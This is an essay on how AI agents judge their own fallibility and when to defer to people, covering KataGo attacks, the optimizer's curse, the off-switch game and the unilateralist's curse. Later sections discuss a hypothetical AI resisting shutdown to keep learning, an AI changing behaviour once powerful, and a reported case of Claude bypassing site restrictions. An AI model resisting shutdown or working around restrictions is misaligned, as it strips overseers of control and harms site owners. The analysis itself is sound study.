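| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The version trained for nine rounds rarely lost to attacks that had been used in its training. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much compute, still beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move. The variants of the attack look similar to humans and are equally easy for them to stop. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never have to learn what a ring is. They think a robust Go program may be possible, but probably only with significant design changes.

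KataGo is still a strong player despite these results. Professionals and enthusiasts used it for years, apparently without anyone finding the trick, and the defences did make attacks harder. The weakness matters when somebody is looking for it. KataGo also failed to forecast that it was about to lose, which shows that an agent's confidence can be wrong in the same situations as its judgement.

### The option that looks best

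An agent can also find the weak points in its own judgement by accident. If it rates many plans and picks the highest-rated one, it will tend to pick a plan that it has overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if each estimate is right on average, the winning estimate will be too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

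Suppose the system deciding about malaria mosquitoes compares ten gene-drive designs that would all do equal good. Its errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within 10 units of the truth. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, so the top-rated design looks about 15.4 units better than it is.

If a second system is twice as accurate, with errors of 5 units, but compares 1,000 designs, a hundred times as many, it overrates the design it picks by slightly more than the first system does. The highest of 1,000 estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the truth, which for this system is about 16.2 units.

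Overrating the winner does harm when the system compares it with doing nothing, but not when the system is only choosing among equals. If every design is really 5 units worse than leaving the mosquitoes alone, the first system will still find at least one that looks better than doing nothing about 97.5 percent of the time, and the second almost always will.

Most real choices would lead to less disappointment than this example. If some designs are much better than others, the winner is more likely to have won on merit, and Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. The example also assumes that the errors are independent, but designs that share most of their parts will share most of their errors, so a thousand variants may amount to only a few dozen separate guesses. Accuracy also matters more than the number of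 designs compared. A system with errors of 1 unit would have to compare more than 10<sup>50</sup> designs before it overrated its winner as badly as the first system does.

There is also a remedy. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The agent starts from a prior, meaning what it believed about such designs before it examined this one, and moves each estimate part of the way back towards it. If true values average m with standard deviation s, and the agent's errors have standard deviation e, then

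adjusted value = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

Suppose m is 0 and s and e are both 10, so the agent halves every estimate. The highest of ten estimates now averages 21.8. Halving it gives an average of 10.9, which is also what the design behind it is worth on average, so there is no disappointment on average.

The adjustment can also change which design ranks first. Suppose a novel design has an estimate of 20 with an error of 20, and a well-studied one has an estimate of 14 with an error of 5. With the same prior, the novel design's estimate drops to 4, while the well-studied one's drops only to 11.2.

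All this depends on the prior. If the agent expects true values to vary by 10 units but all ten designs are worth 0, its top estimate averages 15.4. It halves this to 7.7, so the winner turns out 7.7 units worse than expected on average. If instead designs like these are worth −10 on average and the agent assumes 0, its adjusted values, including the winner's, will be 5 units too high on average.

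An agent can check part of its prior against the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one co-written by the post's author both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of the true values from the data. If a thousand estimates vary by about 10 units, and the agent knows that its errors alone would make them vary that much, it can infer that the designs hardly differ. To do this, it has to know the size of its errors. The method would also miss a mistake that affects every estimate equally, such as overlooking a species that depends on the mosquitoes, because the spread would stay the same.

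### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

One way to reduce the size of the errors is to make each estimate many times and take the average, but this removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in language models is of this kind. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

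error = bias² + variance

A model's error is entirely bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next. The team tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI risk.

Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But when the team compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, while accuracy was about the same.

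Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, however, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to follow a long path reliably.

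Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will often fail at complex tasks in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Several readers disagreed. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Almost all of its error is variance, which the paper counts as incoherence, but RobertM sees no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals against people's interests. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would put people in a much better position, and that measured trends predict superintelligent behaviour better than thought experiments do. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the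 experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is true.

The critics are right that a share of the error does not measure its size or how much harm it does. The tests also had clear targets, so they could show little about what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that the bias from such training would come to dominate as other errors shrink. KataGo's blunder is also closer to bias than to variance, since variants of one trick beat it repeatedly.

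An agent needs to distinguish bias from variance to know how reliable it is. When the team averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Suppose that the malaria system, with its error of 10 units, estimates the value of one design a hundred times. If all of the error varies between attempts, the average will be off by only about 1 unit. If half of the variance comes from a mistake that every attempt repeats, the average will be off by about 7.1 units. The random part of that error will be only 0.7 units, so a system that judged its accuracy by how well its attempts agreed would overestimate it tenfold. The system also can't average over actions that it can take only once, such as a release.

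### Great ability and ordinary error

AI systems in late 2026 achieve impressive results but also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, leads a benchmark of research tasks that experts wrote in fields from biology to engineering, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model comes second on the hard part of a test of research-level physics.

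The firm also measures how often models guess. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, consists of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Artificial Analysis puts this rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, although only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had rates of 4 percent. For every 300 questions a model does not get right, a rate of 59 percent means 177 false answers and a rate of 4 percent means 12.

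More knowledgeable models were not reliably less likely to guess. Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, with 79 percent of its answers correct, and had a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12 percent of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent. A model could get a rate of zero by refusing every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy figure, but the two together show that a model can know more than another without being better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

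Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference makes it much harder for an agent to find and correct its own errors.

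In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains of a similar unevenness in the model, which he says solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

The optimizer's curse grows with the error in the agent's ratings, which helps to explain why a system can be so much better at some tasks than at others. In mathematics, a system can write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step with practically no errors. The system can try a million arguments to find one that works and lose only time, because the computer rejects the faulty ones. No such checker exists for a research article or a gene drive, so the system has to rely on its own ratings or on people's, and a wider search gives it more chances to find something that only looks good.

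### When simple rules win

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that knowing or calculating less can lead to better decisions. For example, an investor who splits savings equally among the available funds may do better than one who tries to calculate the ideal mix from past returns. If this "less is more" effect is general, some human limits might be advantages that a superhuman agent would lack.

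The effect comes from a trade-off between bias and variance. A simple rule leaves things out, which biases it, but it has little to learn from the data, so noise adds little variance. A complex model can fit the world better but needs many cases. Suppose that, after n past cases, a simple rule's squared error is 9 + 10/n and a complex model's is 100/n. With five cases, the simple rule's error is 11 and the complex model's is 20. With ten cases they are equal, and with a hundred the simple rule's error is 9.1 and the complex model's is 1.

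More data therefore removes the advantage when cases are plentiful and the world changes little, as in forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity. But the data has to include relevant cases, and an agent that has read every ecology paper may still have no earlier release of a similar gene drive to learn from. Old cases also stop being relevant when the world changes rapidly. A superhuman agent would lack relevant cases for fewer decisions than people do, but those decisions might include some of the most important ones.

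Even then, an agent that can run the complex model can also choose the simple rule, and it should do so when it knows that its data are scarce. Someone who can only follow the simple rule does equally well in those cases but worse in all the others, so the limit itself doesn't help. The Bayesian adjustment is a compromise between the simple rule and the complex model. It stays close to a simple prior when evidence is weak and moves away from it as evidence improves.

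### Knowing where the errors are

Fallibility itself helps neither the agent nor the people its decisions affect, but it matters a great deal whether the agent knows how fallible it is. Suppose a system judges each of a hundred irreversible projects to be beneficial and is right about ninety of them. Each good project gains 1 unit and each bad one loses 20.

A system that treats all its judgements as certain carries out all hundred projects and loses 110 units. If it accounts only for its overall error rate of one in ten, it calculates an average loss of 1.1 units per project, so it carries out none and breaks even. A better-calibrated system might also identify sixty judgements as solid and place all ten errors among the other forty. It would carry out the sixty projects and gain 60 units. A system that made no errors would gain 90.

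The three fallible systems misjudge the same ten projects, but their results differ by 170 units because each has different information about its own reliability. The last system still leaves thirty good projects undone, and it can recover any of that value only if someone else can tell those projects apart from the ten bad ones.

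## Should an agent that knows it can be wrong defer to others?

An agent that can't tell some of its good projects from its bad ones may do better by letting somebody else decide, provided that person is right often enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out how often is enough, using a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't certain what that is, and it treats the human's decision as evidence.

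The system considering the gene drive thinks that release is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4, and that leaving the mosquitoes alone is worth 0. Releasing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 on average. If the system proposes the release to a health ministry that always judges correctly, the good releases go ahead and the bad ones don't, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the ministry gets one decision in ten wrong, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 15 = 4.8.

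The advantage shrinks as the system grows more confident that the release is good.

| Confidence that release is good | Release at once | Defer to a perfect ministry | Defer to a ministry that errs a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 93% | 8.25 | 9.3 | 8.27 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Deferring to a perfect judge never leaves an agent worse off, for the same reason that free information never does. Deferring to the imperfect ministry stops helping once the agent is about 93 percent confident, because beyond that point the ministry blocks good releases more often than it catches bad ones. If the agent is 99 percent confident, deferring helps only if the ministry is wrong less than 1.5 percent of the time.

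Higher stakes can reverse this. If a bad release caused a loss of 1,000 units, a system that was 99 percent confident would lose 0.1 units on average by releasing at once and gain about 7.9 by deferring to the same ministry. The case for deferring is therefore much stronger for irreversible disasters than for ordinary mistakes.

A flat error rate of one in ten is also a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and who lets an act worth U go ahead with probability

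π(U) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

where a larger β means a more erratic human. If this human wrongly blocks a tenth of the releases worth +10, they wrongly allow only one in 28 of those worth −15. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice responds to the act's real value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the system expects a release to be worth 5 units, deferring to this human gains about 1.2 units when σ is 10 and loses about 1.1 when σ is 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five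 statistics.

A designer might try to keep an agent deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In the example, a system that should be 99 percent confident but defers anyway loses about 0.85 units, while one that should be 60 percent confident but acts as if it were 99 percent sure loses 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from artificial doubt grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which counts against using it on a superhuman agent.

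The robot in this game has no goal except the human's good, so deference is useful to both of them until the human becomes the worse judge. An agent with a different goal would gain nothing from learning that people considered its plan bad for them.

### Obedience with the wrong model

The off-switch game consists of a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. The paper proves that if the robot has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of those preferences, it does at least as well on average as a robot that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the human never gives a bad order. Past orders show what the human cares about, so the robot can recognise a mistaken one. A self-driving car should give up control when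 its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one. It has the most to gain from disobeying an erratic human, but it also learns more slowly from one because the orders are noisier evidence.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of what people can care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features that might matter to the human. When its model left out some features that mattered, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient, but it still did better than the one that always followed orders.

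The gene-drive system would have this problem if it could represent malaria cases, money and the loss of species, but not whether villagers had agreed. If the ministry turned down a cheap, effective field trial because the village had refused it, the system could not represent that reason and would record the decision as the ministry's mistake. After many such cases, which are evidence that its own values are incomplete, the system might instead conclude that the ministry errs 30 percent of the time. It would then stop deferring at 78 percent confidence instead of 93.

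Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test whether its model of human preferences is missing something. One type of robot picks the preferences that make the orders it has seen most likely, so it should follow almost any order if it has seen only that one. It can therefore obey every order during a trial period and check how often the action it would have chosen, based on that order alone, matches the order. If the match is poor, its model is probably missing something, and it should stay obedient. With a trial of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when none were missing. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

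### An agent that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their game is limited because the robot can learn what is good only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty to keep an AI under control.

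The article describes a hypothetical AI that is unsure which of three goals is right but believes that humans know. When it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, it infers that it has been pursuing the wrong goal. It has a reason to let them press the button, because people will pursue the right goal once it is off. But a better option is to watch people until it knows the right goal and then pursue that goal with its own greater abilities.

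In the gene-drive example, deferring to the imperfect ministry was worth 4.8. If the system could study the ministry's past decisions and learn to tell good releases from bad ones 98 percent of the time, deciding for itself would be worth 0.6 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.02 × 15 = 5.76. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to resist shutdown today, because it can't finish learning if somebody turns it off.

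This would do little harm if the AI was going to learn the right goal. The danger is that the right goal may not be among the possibilities it considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might pay close attention to people, but it would learn only which colour they prefer.

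According to the article, some remedies defeat themselves. Designers could make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, but then it would have no reason to expect people to pursue that goal after the shutdown. They could also give it doubts that no evidence can resolve, but it would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. An AI that could never find out whether the right goal was to make paperclips or staples would make half of each, because that scores better, averaged over the two goals, than anything people would do with the universe.

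To keep deferring, the AI would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will be wrong even after considering all the evidence, including that people want to stop it. The article compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone in Damascus that they will have chosen the wrong city whether they stay or flee to Aleppo. Some unusual decision theories can represent this situation, but the article leaves open whether anyone can build a safe AI on one.

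Both sides accept that an agent defers less as it learns. Milli and colleagues consider this an improvement as long as the agent's model is right. The LessWrong article stresses that nobody knows how to write down a set of possible goals that is sure to contain the right one. If the right goal is missing, learning could remove the agent's reason to defer without correcting that mistake. This is a convincing reason to doubt that uncertainty alone will keep a superhuman agent deferential for good. It is a weaker reason to reject using uncertainty temporarily, with a system that cannot yet foresee what it will learn or do much to avoid shutdown.

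An agent that knew exactly what people valued might still need facts from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could lack crucial information that the human has. The ministry might know, for instance, that a neighbouring country was about to start its own trial. The system would then have good reason to ask the ministry, but if it could get the fact by asking, it wouldn't have to let the ministry make the decision.

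### Doubting the reasoning without doubting the goal

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a truly intelligent system would not stick to a mad plan in the first place. He disputes a scenario in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, despite their protests.

Such an AI would know that its more abstract concepts might not match anything definite in the world and that its probabilities could be wrong. It would also know that it had to cut its searches short, so its conclusions might depend on where it stopped. If everybody told it that the plan was insane, this would be strong evidence that its reasoning had failed somewhere. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the AI treats its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical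 Infallibility. He finds it incredible that a system could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still ignore what it knows about its own errors.

A small calculation supports him on factual errors. Suppose half of harmful releases would provoke universal condemnation, compared with one in 200 good ones. A system that was 99 percent sure its release was good should be only about 50 percent sure after everyone condemns the release. In the gene-drive example, the system needs to be at least 60 percent sure for release to break even, so a system that took its own fallibility seriously would stop.

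The standard reply appears in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper. The first commenter says the AI in the scenario understands that people hate the drip and that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because its goal is to make people happy, and what its programmers want has no bearing on that. Another commenter suggests that Loosemore is really describing "goal infallibility". An AI that aims to make human brain chemistry match a particular pattern might take advice about chemistry but would treat arguments about true happiness as irrelevant.

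The condemnation in the calculation above therefore matters to the system only if it is evidence about whether the plan meets the system's goal. If the goal is to do what people would endorse on reflection, universal outrage bears directly on that question. If the goal is to have as few malaria cases as possible, the outrage counts only when it suggests that the plan would fail to stop malaria. The same commenter describes an intermediate case, an AI that does whatever its programmers say will make people happy. It could accept that it had misunderstood the programmers, but no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

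Loosemore answers that the doctrine is only his name for the behaviour these writers predict, in which an AI sees overwhelming evidence that its plan conflicts with the purpose of its goal and carries out the plan anyway. He accepts that some planning systems would behave like this, but thinks they would do absurd things throughout their development and so never learn enough about the world to outwit humanity. He would prefer a system with no single supreme goal, in which a very large number of weak constraints influence every decision, as in a neural network.

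The prediction that badly designed systems will fail early is the weak point of this argument. In a version of Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example that Loosemore quotes, the AI produces real smiles while it is weak and switches to tiny molecular ones once it has the power to make them. KataGo is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since it became superhuman at Go while still vulnerable to the ring attack. That flaw was in its judgement, not its goal, but it shows that a system can become very capable without fixing every serious fault.

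### Many agents and one release

An agent has another reason to defer when several agents could each release the mosquitoes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each member estimates the value of the act with some error, so a harmful act happens if just one of them overrates it badly enough. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and the landowner Thomas Austin did so because he expected a few rabbits to do little harm. The paper lists gene drives among the modern cases.

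If each of N agents has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With ten agents and a 5 percent chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 40 percent. With a hundred agents and a 1 percent chance of error each, it is 63 percent. This can happen even if no one in the group is selfish or biased. The optimizer's curse has the same structure, but with one agent comparing many options. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time could reasonably trust itself if it were the only one able to act, but it should be much more careful if ninety-nine others like it have looked at the same release and held back.

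Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid the curse. The first is for agents to share and discuss their evidence, although this is often slow and may not produce agreement. The second is for each agent to correct for the curse on its own, by asking what the act would be worth if its estimate were the highest in the group, since that is when its decision changes the outcome. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each of four only on estimates above 1. Most people couldn't do this calculation, but a superhuman agent could do it easily if it knew roughly how many others could act.

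The third way is to defer in action but keep one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The group might follow existing law or hold a majority vote. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards acting, because only one person's errors would then count. A vote is better because it uses many people's estimates. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should have a vote. The agents able to release a gene drive may be those who already liked the idea enough to develop one, while the release would also affect millions of people who can't.

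Deferring to everybody also has a problem, because one mistaken agent can then block a good action. If a release needs the consent of ten governments, and each has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a good release as harmful, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 40 percent. Bostrom and colleagues use vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The remedy is for each agent to be less willing to act or block alone.

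Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this side of the argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if his colleagues would not. They add that earlier societies may have deferred to authority so much that some extra unilateral action did them good. That benefit would not carry over to a group that doesn't defer too much, and there is no obvious reason why a group of superhuman agents would.

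The formula assumes independent errors, a poor assumption for copies of one AI system. If ten copies share all their mistakes, the chance that at least one wrongly releases the mosquitoes is 5 percent, the same as for a single copy. But a vote among the copies would not help. A majority of ten independent agents would wrongly approve a harmful release about three times in a million, while ten identical copies would do so 5 percent of the time.

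Real copies would probably be somewhere in between, because language models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose each copy's 5 percent risk combines a 3 percent chance of a mistake that all the copies share with about a 2 percent chance of one specific to that copy. The chance that at least one of the ten acts is then about 21 percent. A vote would reduce this only to about 3 percent, because it can't remove the shared mistakes. Copies also make the worst outcome larger. If fifty countries each rely on a copy to judge the same harmful release, on average two and a half of them will get bad advice, whether or not the copies share their errors. But if the copies share all their errors, there is a 5 percent chance that all fifty countries will get bad advice.

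### Humble, cautious and multilateral

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but he doesn't share their near-certainty. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests that designers could reduce the risk by giving such an AI three traits.

Schwitzgebel thinks a superintelligence that knows it can be wrong would be humble, meaning that it would see a real chance that those who disagree with it are right. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate but accepts that a student might be right about a particular passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert colleague who disagrees, and a superintelligence could imagine another superintelligence. It would also be cautious, taking a small step and watching how people react before reassessing. Finally,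 it would be multilateral, seeking support from humans, and from AI systems with different designs and goals, before doing anything disruptive.

Schwitzgebel objects to standard decision theory mainly because it has each person decide for the whole world. If 99 percent of people think an outcome would be bad and one person who can bring it about disagrees, that person should go ahead, according to the theory. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and he argues that an agent should often refrain from doing what it thinks best. He cites Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that existing institutions had been tested over time and that sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. Schwitzgebel thinks superintelligence would make this problem worse in one respect. Two superintelligent systems that used their full capacity to respond to each other could not predict each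 other in time, because predicting the other system might require running all of its reasoning.

His proposal addresses some weaknesses of simple deference. Consulting systems with different designs is much more informative than consulting copies. He also rules out manipulation, which matters because the ministry in the off-switch game is useful only while its decisions depend on whether the release is good. If the system could persuade the ministry to approve everything, deferring would be worth 0 at 60 percent confidence, the same as releasing without asking.

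The professor is a weaker model for the relationship between a superintelligence and people, because a professor can listen to every student with an open mind and still set the grades. Bostrom and colleagues ask for nearly the opposite, an agent that may be privately certain but doesn't act alone. That restraint is worth more than open-mindedness to the people a gene drive would affect. In Schwitzgebel's proposal it comes from multilaterality and caution, with humility as a reason for both. According to the argument about fully updated deference, a system that asked for approval only because it was unsure would stop asking once it was sure. Schwitzgebel also presents the traits as things designers could instil, so this argument applies to any part of the restraint that rests only on uncertainty.

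Commenters on the post object only to Schwitzgebel's second precedent, ancient Daoism. He imagines a superintelligence that values human life as a nature lover values wild animals, letting events take their sometimes painful course. Jared Harris welcomes the professor's kind of humility without reservation, because it involves a real exchange with other people. He worries that the Daoist version could turn into preserving natural beauty at people's expense, or into steering people so quietly that they think they did everything themselves. Schwitzgebel replied that he was inclined to agree. A later anonymous comment goes further and says that seeing people as wildlife would give an AI almost unlimited licence to experiment on them or manage them. In the malaria case, a Daoist system might not release the gene drive, but it might also not help anyone who asked for a vaccine.

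### Restrictions as information

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to think and behave, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does contain. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct such rules itself, and to find the best action in cases the rules didn't anticipate. This avoids the rigidity that Loosemore criticises, but it also makes Claude's restraint depend on how well it judges when to hold back.

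That judgement has sometimes been poor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. It often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for instance to reach data that required a fee or to get past limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

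A restriction is a decision somebody has already made, usually without explaining it. In the terms of the off-switch game, it carries information about what people want, and an agent that treats it as a technical obstacle ignores that information. Claude may have judged that a particular limit didn't matter, which would be overconfidence, or it may not have considered why the limit was there, which would be closer to the missing features that Milli and colleagues studied. Better calibration would help only with the first problem. Whichever problem it was, Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

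## Is there any use in deciding slowly?

Asking a ministry for approval takes time, and so do the small, cautious steps that Schwitzgebel recommends. For people, thinking slowly usually means acting slowly too. Someone who spends a week on a decision acts a week later, which gives everyone else a week to object. But a fast machine can think at great length and still act before anyone has time to respond.

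A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could put a year of human thought into the gene drive in under nine hours and release the mosquitoes the same day. If it consulted the ministry for a week instead, it would have time for 19 years of human thought while it waited. The wait need not bother the system, since it could work on something else or switch itself off until the reply came. But the delay would harm other people, about 11,700 of whom die of malaria each week at the 2024 rate. The system would also have to leave its proposal unchanged during the consultation, or the ministry might approve a plan that the system had since rewritten.

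### What only the world can reveal

The economic argument for waiting comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. An owner who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but building on it can't be undone. If the owner may learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, known as quasi-option value, even if the owner doesn't mind risk. The OECD lists three conditions for this benefit: uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn.

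Suppose that releasing the gene drive is worth +100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If the system first ran a trial that showed for certain whether the drive was good, it could release only a good one. Even if the trial and the delay reduced the value by 10, waiting would have an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.

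Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that economists call option value. One is the value of what the agent learns if it waits, which is 45 here because the trial removes an expected loss of 0.3 × 150. The other is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 35 after subtracting the 10 lost by running the trial.

The trial's advantage depends on the release being irreversible. If the system could recall the mosquitoes after a bad release had done only a tenth of its harm, releasing now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 15 = 65.5. That is better than running the trial first, because the release would itself serve as a trial.

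A more capable system might not need the trial. If reasoning alone raised its confidence from 70 to 99 percent, releasing now would be worth 97.5 and waiting 89. In general, with p for the probability that the release is good, waiting is better when

(1 − p) × 150 > 10

so the system should run the trial if it is less than about 93 percent confident.

However, the system can't count on its reasoning to support the release. If it is 70 percent confident now and well calibrated, and further thought will leave it either 99 percent or 1 percent confident, it should expect to end up at 99 percent about 70 percent of the time. Thinking first is then worth about 0.70 × 97.5, or 69 units, which still beats the trial. But a fairly small amount of overconfidence can make skipping the trial a mistake. If judgements that the system holds with 99 percent confidence are right only 90 percent of the time,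 releasing on one of them is worth 75 units and waiting is worth 80.

Some facts also can't be learned by reasoning alone. The system might learn a lot by reanalysing old field data, but it can't learn about a species that nobody has recorded just by thinking. It also has to wait for a rainy season to see how the altered mosquitoes fare over one. Waiting therefore becomes less valuable as an agent gets better at working things out, but it may still have some value.

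### The flash crash

The US stock market on 6 May 2010 is an example of what can happen when machines act faster than people can respond. Share indices fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes that afternoon and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

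At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had used human traders as well as programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

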